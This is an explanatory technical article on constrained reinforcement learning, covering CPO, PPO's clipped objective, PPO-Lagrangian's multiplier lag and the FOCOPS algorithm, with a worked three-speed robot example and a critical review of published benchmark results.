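# First-order and clipped-objective methods for constrained policy optimization

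## Constrained policy optimization and why cheaper methods were sought

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned more. Constrained policy optimization adds a second number, called the cost, and limits the average cost the agent may incur. For a delivery robot, the reward might measure how quickly it arrives and the cost how often it hits something. The aim is to maximize reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

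A designer could do without a ceiling on cost by subtracting the cost from the reward with some fixed weight and then running ordinary reinforcement learning, but the weight is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The robot pursued reward and incurred huge costs when the weight was 1, and it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5. A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable level of harm and leaves the algorithm to find the weight.

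Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was the first general-purpose method for training neural network policies under constraints that guaranteed each update would nearly satisfy them. It requires a lot of computation, and most later work tries to achieve the same aim with simpler methods.

### The constrained problem

The standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $R(s,a)$ and a cost $C(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it picks $a$ in $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The return and the cost return of a policy are the expected discounted totals

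$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximize $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. (A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit; one is enough to explain the methods.) Note that the limit applies to an average. A policy that is harmless nine times in ten and very costly the tenth time can still be feasible.

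Most of the algorithms use advantages. The reward advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, minus the expected return from following $\pi$ from $s$. It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is defined the same way with cost in place of reward, so a positive value means the action leads to a higher expected cost than the policy's average.

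### A robot with three speeds

For example, a robot chooses once among fast, medium and slow. Nothing follows the choice, so $\gamma=0$. The cost limit is 0.3.

| Speed | Reward | Cost | Current probability | Reward advantage | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.26 |

The current policy earns a reward of $0.2\cdot 1+0.3\cdot 0.5=0.35$ at a cost of $0.2\cdot 1+0.3\cdot 0.2=0.26$. It is feasible, but it chooses slow half the time, which earns no reward. Always choosing medium would earn 0.5 at a cost of 0.2, which is 0.1 below the limit of 0.3. Each unit of probability moved from medium to fast adds 0.8 to the cost, so the robot can move $0.1/0.8=0.125$. The resulting policy chooses fast with probability 0.125 and medium with probability 0.875, with a cost of exactly 0.3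 and a reward of $0.125+0.4375=0.5625$.

We can show that no feasible policy does better by combining reward and cost into one objective, $R-\lambda C$, where the weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Moving probability from medium to fast adds 0.5 to reward and 0.8 to cost per unit of probability, so $\lambda=0.5/0.8=0.625$. With this weight, fast and medium both score 0.375 and slow scores 0. No policy can average more than 0.375 on the combined objective, so no policy with a cost of at most 0.3 can have a reward above $0.375+0.625\cdot 0.3=0.5625$. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises with the cost limit $d$, so raising $d$ from 0.3 to 0.31 would raise the best reward by 0.00625.

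The best policy here is a mixture, which is typical of CMDPs. With $K$ constraints, an optimal policy needs to mix at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains this using the linear-programming form of the problem.

### Judging a new policy from old data

Real problems have too many states for this kind of arithmetic, so algorithms improve the policy in steps. Before each step they need an estimate of how a candidate policy $\pi'$ would do, and they have data only from the current policy $\pi$. Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma (2002) gives the exact difference:

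$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\rho^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The gain is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there.

Old data has the wrong actions and the wrong states. The actions are easy to correct. If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time and the candidate would choose it 30% of the time, each occurrence in the data should count 1.5 times. This factor is the probability ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$. The states have no such cheap correction, since finding out where the new policy goes means running it. The usual answer is to keep the old policy's states and accept the error:

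$$L(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

This is the surrogate for the reward, and putting $J_C$ and $A_C$ in place of $J$ and $A$ gives the surrogate for the cost. At $\pi'=\pi$ the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as the true return, which is why *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) treats such surrogates as first-order approximations. Further away it drifts, because a robot that changes its habits finds itself in different places. (The three-speed robot has only one state, so its surrogates are exact.)

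### The CPO update

CPO maximizes the reward surrogate, holds the cost surrogate under the limit, and allows only policies close enough to the current one for the surrogates to be trustworthy:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\ &\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

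The last line uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the states in the data. The policies within a divergence of $\delta$ from the current policy form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 in their experiments. The best policy for the three-speed robot is at a divergence of about 0.88 from the current one, so CPO would approach it over many updates.

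How far over the limit can such an update land? The cost surrogate is wrong only because it uses the old policy's states, so the question comes down to how much the states can shift. The authors proved that the shift is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that difference to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside the trust region. Putting the pieces together gives

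$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that average is furthest from zero. A smaller trust region or a shorter horizon (a smaller $\gamma$) tightens the bound.

A stricter version of the update adds to the cost surrogate a penalty for distance from the current policy. Every policy then provably stays within the limit, provided the first one does. "Constrained Policy Optimization" does not use this version because the penalties are so large for $\gamma$ near 1 that the steps might be tiny. CPO therefore trades some safety for speed, and even the bound above holds only for a policy that solves the update exactly.

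### What solving it takes

For a neural network nobody solves it exactly. CPO replaces the problem with a simpler one near the current parameters. Write $x$ for the change in the parameters, $g$ and $b$ for the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess over the limit. A Taylor expansion then gives

$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\quad \tfrac12 x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

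Reward and cost become straight lines. The KL divergence needs a second-order term, because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. The matrix $H$ in that term is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each pair of parameters jointly affects the policy's probabilities. The solution is

$$x=\frac{1}{\eta}H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost and $\eta$ the one on the trust region. CPO computes both afresh at every update, and with a single constraint there is a formula for them.

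$H^{-1}$ is the computationally demanding part of the update because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter of the network. Two hidden layers of 256 units have 65,536 weights between them, so $H$ would have more than four billion entries for those weights alone. CPO avoids inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ through a series of products between $H$ and a vector.

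The computed step may still violate the constraints, so CPO runs a backtracking line search, shortening the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy them. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can satisfy the constraints, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost without regard to reward, then runs another line search. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also added a learned term to the cost that predicts whether the agent is about to enter an unsafe state.

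Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, identify three sources of error in this procedure: the finite sample of trajectories, the Taylor expansion, and the approximate inverse. Only the first is unavoidable. They argue that these errors often produce infeasible updates, and that the steps used to restore feasibility waste samples and do not always work.

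### PPO's clipped objective

The same problem had already arisen in reinforcement learning without constraints. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) is in effect CPO without the cost constraint, and it too solves a constrained problem at every update. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) says this makes TRPO inefficient and hard to apply at large scale. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) points out that TRPO is also incompatible with networks that use dropout (random noise during training) or share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. It proposes replacing TRPO with PPO, a first-order method that needs only gradients.

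PPO drops the KL constraint and changes the objective so that large moves stop paying. Let $r$ be the probability ratio for an action in the data and $A$ its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip holds $r$ within the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. The width $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2 and has nothing to do with the $\epsilon_C$ of CPO's bound.

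For an action with a positive advantage, the objective rises as the action becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat, so the gradient from this action is zero. If the ratio has fallen below 0.8, perhaps because updates for other actions lowered it, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still raises the action's probability.

When the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the action becomes less likely, until the ratio reaches 0.8, and is flat below that. If the ratio has risen above 1.2, a bad action has become more likely, and the unclipped term reduces its probability again.

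| | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio inside the band | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative advantage | no push | push down | push down |

The minimum therefore removes the incentive for further change only where that change would appear to improve the objective, while changes that worsen the objective still count in full. Clipping does not keep the ratio inside the band, and Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns against treating it as a hard trust region or a safety guarantee.

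Policy updates need some limit of this kind. Schulman and colleagues compared several options on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping.

PPO's objective, however, does not include costs. For the three-speed robot, fast and medium have positive advantages and slow has a negative one. The clipped objective reaches its maximum once fast has probability 0.24, medium 0.36 and slow 0.40. That policy earns a reward of 0.42 and incurs a cost of 0.312, so a single modest update is enough to break the cost limit.

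### PPO-Lagrangian and its slow multiplier

The simplest repair is to give PPO a combined advantage,

$$A_\lambda(s,a)=A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a),$$

and to adjust the multiplier after each batch of data:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, at a speed set by the learning rate $\alpha$. This method is PPO-Lagrangian, the best-known primal-dual method, so called because it updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats $\lambda$ as a learned penalty for violations and notes that the change to PPO requires little code. Implementations differ in detail. For example, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) clips the reward and cost terms separately and divides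 the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not cause oversized steps.

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method and found that CPO did better. It kept the cost close to the limit on all their tasks, while the primal-dual method frequently over- or under-corrected. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reported the opposite result in a larger test. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Results were averaged over 18 tasks and scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. CPO kept 0.78 of PPO's return, but its excess over the cost limit was still 0.59 of PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess to 0.026. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's result to its approximation errors.

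That comparison calls for some caution because it rests on three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor that had given CPO its safety margin. PPO-Lagrangian also lost much of the return, keeping only 0.24 of it, and its return on the four-legged robot was close to zero. Still, it stayed within the limit much better than CPO and takes far less computation to run. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) credits such results with turning the field toward first-order methods.

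PPO-Lagrangian is slow to correct violations because the multiplier moves only after a violation has appeared in the data, and then only by a small amount. The three-speed robot shows this delay if, to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each update moves the policy straight to whatever is best at the current $\lambda$. The best speed is fast when $\lambda$ is below 0.625 and medium from there up to 2.5. With $\lambda$ starting at 0 and $\alpha=0.1$, the robot goes fast at a cost of 1, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.07 per update. It takes nine updates for $\lambda$ to reach 0.63, when the robot switches to medium. The cost is then 0.2, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.62 and the robot goes fast again.

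From then on it repeats a cycle of one fast policy and seven medium ones. Over the cycle, the robot is fast one time in eight, which is the best mixture, and its average cost is exactly 0.3. But no single policy in the cycle is the best one, and the fast policy has a cost more than three times the limit. Actual PPO updates move the policy only part of the way, so the swings are smoother.

Stooke and colleagues explain the swings with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. It rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, when the extra penalty is no longer needed. The cost then falls too low, the multiplier shrinks, and the cycle repeats, with the multiplier a quarter of a period behind the cost.

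A higher learning rate $\alpha$ shortens the delay. In Safety Gym runs, raising it shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, but returns fell because the multiplier swung between extremes in response to noise. Starting with a high multiplier can also reduce returns. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1000 on their simplest robot, the robot respected the limit but could lose much of its return. Staying within the limit early in training doesn't show that the multiplier is right. Under the primal-dual method, their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

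Stooke and colleagues proposed adding two terms to the multiplier. The first is proportional to the current violation, so its penalty appears and disappears with the violation. The second responds to how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier can act before the limit is crossed. The first term damped most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of learning rates, and the second removed the overshoot in the task they show. The two terms add two settings to tune and leave the policy update unchanged. Belouadah and colleagues still list this "dual-lag effect" in 2026 as a main defect of primal-dual methods. Theory offers little help, since the proofs that such methods converge have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy.

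## FOCOPS: finding the best allowed policy, then fitting the network to it

CPO needs second derivatives because it searches for the best update over a network's parameters, which affect action probabilities in complicated ways. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, avoids second derivatives by splitting the update into two steps. The first step finds the policy that would be the best update if the action probabilities in each state could take any values. This problem has an almost complete analytical solution. The second step trains the network to match that policy, which requires only first derivatives.

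Earlier methods had used the same plan for reinforcement learning without cost limits, at least since work by Peters and colleagues in 2010. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), another two-step method from 2020, instead takes a TRPO step that ignores the cost and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit. Both steps use second-order approximations.

In FOCOPS, $\nu$ is the multiplier on the cost, which is written $\lambda$ in CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS uses $\lambda$ for the multiplier on the trust region, which is written $\eta$ in CPO.

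### Why the problem is easy without a network

With the network set aside, CPO's update keeps its objective and both its constraints, but $\pi$ can now be any policy at all. The cost constraint is easier to work with in the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le\tilde d,$$

where $\tilde d=(1-\gamma)(d-J_C(\pi_k))$ is the room left under the cost limit, rescaled to match the average on the left.

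The wider choice of policies makes the problem convex. The states come from the old policy, so they stay fixed while $\pi$ varies. The average advantages for reward and cost are therefore linear in the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$, and the KL divergence is convex in $\pi$. As a result, a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, and any locally best policy is the best overall. Neither property holds for network parameters, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies.

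Convexity alone does not guarantee that solving the problem with multipliers gives the right answer, so Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Optimization in Policy Space for Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the FOCOPS paper, also check Slater's condition. The current policy meets this condition if it is feasible, because its distance from itself is zero, which is strictly less than $\delta$. Strong duality then holds, so we can first find the best policy for any given pair of multipliers, then choose the multipliers, and still reach the original problem's optimal value.

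### The exponential form of the ideal policy

Attaching $\nu$ to the cost constraint and $\lambda$ to the trust region gives the Lagrangian

$$\lambda\delta+\nu\tilde d+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k}}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\Big)\Big].$$

With the multipliers fixed, the choice of probabilities in one state has no effect on any other state, so we can solve each state separately. The probabilities in a state must sum to 1, which requires one more multiplier, $\zeta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ to zero gives

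$$A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)-\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}+1\Big)+\zeta=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a|s)$ gives the old probability times an exponential, times a constant that is the same for every action in the state. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum over all actions of $\pi_k(a|s)$ times the exponential.

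The exponent is the combined advantage from PPO-Lagrangian, divided by $\lambda$. The multiplier $\nu$ converts cost into units of reward, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy responds to the combined advantage. If one action's combined advantage exceeds another's by $0.69\lambda$, the update doubles the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the old one, while as $\lambda$ approaches 0, the policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest combined advantage.

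The multipliers still have to be chosen. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the Lagrangian reduces the sum in each state to $\lambda\log Z(s)$, so the right multipliers are those that solve

$$\min_{\lambda,\nu\ge 0}\;\lambda\delta+\nu\tilde d+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k}}\big[\log Z(s)\big].$$

This is the dual problem. It has only two unknowns, however large the network is.

### The three-speed robot again

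For the three-speed robot, let $\lambda=1$. With $\nu=0$, the cost does not affect the update, which weights each speed's probability by the exponential of its reward. The resulting policy has a cost of 0.418, well over the limit of 0.3. Raising $\nu$ to 0.68 brings the cost down to the limit.

| Policy | Fast | Medium | Slow | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.260 |
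| $\lambda=1$, $\nu=0$ | 0.353 | 0.322 | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| $\lambda=1$, $\nu=0.68$ | 0.228 | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.407 | 0.300 |

The policy in the last row has a KL divergence of about 0.015 from the current one. So, up to rounding, $\lambda=1$ and $\nu=0.68$ solve the dual problem for a trust region of $\delta=0.015$. This means that no policy within that distance earns more without breaking the limit.

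One update gets the robot only part of the way to the best reward of 0.5625. If we repeat the update with $\lambda=1$, each time choosing the $\nu$ that makes the cost exactly 0.3, the reward is 0.428 after two updates and 0.546 after ten.

### Fitting the network

The ideal policy is a formula and usually does not match any setting of the network's parameters $\theta$. Sampling from it is also hard when actions are continuous, since $Z(s)$ is then an integral over every possible action. FOCOPS therefore trains the network to minimize the average KL divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ over the states in the data. Inserting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives, for each state,

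$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)+\log Z(s)-\frac1\lambda\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\big(A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)\big).$$

The awkward term $\log Z(s)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient. Weighting the old policy's actions by the probability ratio, as in the surrogates, leaves

$$\nabla_\theta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

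This expression can be estimated from data that the old policy gathered, without the Fisher matrix. If the order of the policies in the divergence were reversed, to $D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the average would run over the ideal policy's actions, and $Z(s)$ would reappear in their weights.

Following this gradient downhill is equivalent to raising the combined surrogate minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old policy. FOCOPS is thus closer to PPO-Lagrangian than its derivation suggests. At the start of an update, the network still equals the old policy and the KL term has zero gradient, so for the same $\nu$ both methods begin in the same direction. Their directions then differ as the policy moves, because PPO's clipping removes the incentive to go further, while the KL term in FOCOPS pulls the policy back more strongly the further it goes. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper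 by Zhang and colleagues made a similar point about TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds the same kind of cost multiplier to TRPO, writing that apart from the KL constraint, its gradient might look very similar to that of FOCOPS.

### What the practical algorithm changes

The derivation requires solving the dual problem before every update. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for large problems because doing so requires computing $Z(s)$, so they replace both multipliers with approximations.

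The researchers kept $\lambda$ fixed throughout training, at a value they chose by trying several. They argued that $\lambda$ resembles the temperature in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of methods that reward randomness, where a fixed temperature had already worked well. They used 1.5 for most of their experiments.

The cost multiplier has to keep changing, or nothing would enforce the limit. The derivative of $\lambda\log Z(s)$ with respect to $\nu$ is minus the average cost advantage under $\pi^*$, so the derivative of the dual objective is

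$$\tilde d-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi^*}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

(Corollary 2 of the paper has the reward advantage $A$ here, but this is a misprint, since the proof in the appendix gives the cost advantage.) The average in this expression is hard to compute because it is taken over the ideal policy's actions. Zhang and colleagues set the term to zero, reasoning that $\pi^*$ is close to $\pi_k$ and that the old policy's own advantages average to zero. The misprint therefore does not affect the algorithm, since the same reasoning applies to either advantage. The resulting update is PPO-Lagrangian's rule, which changes the multiplier by $\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)$, with an added cap, $\nu_{\max}$.

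The omitted term can be large enough to change whether $\nu$ rises. The three-speed robot has 0.04 of room under its limit, while the ideal policy for $\lambda=1$ and $\nu=0$ would raise its cost by 0.158. The full derivative is $0.04-0.158=-0.118$, so $\nu$ should rise. Without the last term, the derivative is $+0.04$ and $\nu$ stays at zero. FOCOPS would then train the robot toward the ideal policy, which has a cost of 0.418, and $\nu$ would start to rise only after a violation appeared in a batch of data. FOCOPS therefore has the same delay as PPO-Lagrangian.

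*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also derives an ideal policy in closed form under a cost limit and a trust region, but it finds both multipliers by solving the convex dual problem.

Two further rules in FOCOPS keep the network near the old policy, where the gradient is reliable. If the KL divergence in a sampled state exceeds $\delta$, FOCOPS leaves that state out of the gradient. If the average over the batch exceeds $\delta$, it stops the update and gathers new data. A reviewer objected that the omitted states might be those where the network most needs to move closer to the ideal policy. That is not necessarily true, because the network starts each update at the old policy and has to move away from it to approach the ideal one.

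These rules limit how far a badly chosen $\nu$ can move the policy in one update. For the three-speed robot, the highest-reward policy within a divergence of 0.02 has a cost of about 0.33, which is over the limit but far below 0.418.

The whole algorithm is then short. In the speed-limit experiments, described below, each iteration went as follows:

1. Run the current policy for 2,048 steps.
2. Estimate its total cost and the two kinds of advantage, using one learned value estimate for reward and another for cost.
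3. Adjust $\nu$ once, with a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Make up to ten passes over the data in small batches of 64, updating the value estimates and the policy, and stop early if the average divergence exceeds 0.02.

OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, departs from the original derivation by dividing the combined advantage by $1+\nu$ and adding an adjustable bonus for randomness. The division has the same effect as replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda(1+\nu)$, so policy updates become more conservative as the cost multiplier $\nu$ grows. In the original derivation, the ideal policy has no such dependence at fixed $\lambda$. Belouadah and colleagues used OmniSafe for their 2026 comparison of FOCOPS with other methods.

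### The 2020 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Six involve robots that learn to walk, hop or swim under a speed limit, set at half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million steps of training. The other two are versions of the circle task from the CPO paper, where the safe zone is a strip narrower than the circle. Training lasted one million steps on the speed tasks and ten million on the circle tasks, with ten random seeds for each method.

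The table gives the average reward at the end of training, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1291 (98.8) | 1406 (100.3) | 1830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1141 (151.5) | 1471 (150.1) | 1612 (152.4) |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1434 (81.3) | 1167 (80.4) | 1953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 471 (18.9) | 3953 (15.8) | 4530 (18.6) |
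| Swimmer | 24.52 | 29.7 (24.7) | 20.3 (23.9) | 31.9 (25.3) |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2074 (81.7) | 1040 (78.1) | 2486 (81.3) |
| Ant-Circle | 50 | 637 (50.4) | 391 (50.0) | 966 (49.9) |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 1025 (50.3) | 671 (47.9) | 1106 (49.9) |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all eight tasks, including 30% more on Ant. It also earned more than TRPO-Lagrangian on every task except HalfCheetah, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned 1622 but exceeded the cost limit by nearly 9%.

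CPO's average cost was at or below the limit on every task, while FOCOPS finished slightly over on HalfCheetah and 3% over on Swimmer. FOCOPS earned more reward partly because it used more of the allowed cost. On Humanoid, CPO left about a fifth of the allowed cost unused. This doesn't explain FOCOPS's advantage on Ant, where the two methods had nearly the same cost.

The PPO-Lagrangian score of 471 on Humanoid, about a tenth of the FOCOPS score, looks doubtful. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that PPO-Lagrangian reached 65% of unconstrained PPO's return on that task and FOCOPS reached 84%. In the tests of the cap on $\nu$, discussed below, PPO-Lagrangian reached between 55% and 73% on Humanoid. FOCOPS still scores higher, but probably by much less than the published table suggests.

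The speed tasks are also an odd test of safety. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper noted that speed contributes to both the reward and the cost, which makes it unclear what else the robot is learning to do. All the tasks have a single constraint, and the main comparison uses one cost limit per task. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues trained FOCOPS on the speed tasks with limits at 25% and 75% of unconstrained PPO's cost, and report that it learned to stay within those too.

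They also tested trained speed-limit agents for ten episodes on random seeds not used in training. FOCOPS scored highest on every robot except Hopper. For each method, they used the agent from the best training seed among those that met the limit at the end of training, so the results show how well a good run holds up but provide little evidence about a typical one.

FOCOPS took slightly longer than CPO on most tasks in these experiments, because it makes many small gradient steps where CPO makes one large one. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the tests give little evidence of how much computation FOCOPS would save on large models.

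### Sensitivity to the two multipliers

FOCOPS has two settings that CPO does not, the fixed $\lambda$ and the cap on $\nu$. Zhang and colleagues report that its performance is largely insensitive to both. Removing the cap reduced performance by an average of 0.3% compared with the best cap, 2. Values of $\lambda$ other than the best, 1.5, reduced performance by an average of 7.4%.

The average for $\lambda$ covers values from 0.1 to 5, across which the return varied widely. Between 1 and 3, the return stayed within a few percent of the best. At 0.1, it fell from 73% of unconstrained PPO's return to 53%, and on Walker2d it halved. Users who start from the published value probably have little to worry about, but they may need to tune $\lambda$ again for a task with rewards on a very different scale. The code normalizes the advantages in each batch, which should reduce this problem.

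The KL rules may also make the fixed $\lambda$ look safer than it is. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper suggested that $\delta$ acts somewhat like an adaptive $\lambda$, because the early stop cuts the update short when $\lambda$ is too small and the policy moves too fast. The sensitivity tests varied $\lambda$ with $\delta$ held fixed, so they cannot separate the two effects.

The cap matters more for safety than the figure of 0.3% suggests. With a cap of 1, the average reward was slightly higher than with a cap of 2, but the cost on HalfCheetah rose to 61% of unconstrained PPO's, above the 50% limit. The penalty could not grow large enough to enforce the limit. Removing the cap avoids this problem and barely reduces FOCOPS's reward. Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss for PPO-Lagrangian, whose average return fell from 66% of unconstrained PPO's with a cap of 1 to 55% with no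 cap.

### What the safety bound covers

The ideal policy satisfies the same worst-case bound as an exact CPO update, but the bound does not apply to the network that FOCOPS trains.

Part of the gap comes from fitting, since the network may end an update some distance from its target policy. The target itself may also lack the guarantee, because the theorem requires the $\lambda$ and $\nu$ that solve the dual problem, while the practical algorithm uses a fixed $\lambda$ and a delayed $\nu$. With $\gamma=0$, as for the three-speed robot, the error term in the bound is zero, so the true ideal policy has a cost of at most 0.3, but the practical algorithm's first target has a cost of 0.418.

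A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked whether this could make FOCOPS less safe than CPO or PCPO in some environments. CPO's approximations also break its guarantee, so neither CPO nor FOCOPS has a proof that covers the policy it deploys. However, CPO's line search checks the estimated cost of each step. FOCOPS checks only how far the policy has moved, and a small move can still push the cost over the limit.

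The theorem also assumes that the current policy is feasible. If its cost is too far over the limit, the problem has no solution for the network to fit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy violated this assumption from the start on Swimmer, and they report that it also recovered from violations on Ant-Circle. In both cases the multiplier $\nu$ rose while the cost was too high and eventually brought the policy back. FOCOPS has no equivalent of CPO's recovery step, so it relies on $\nu$ alone to recover, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long this will take. The assumption can fail again later in training whenever an update pushes the cost too far over the limit.

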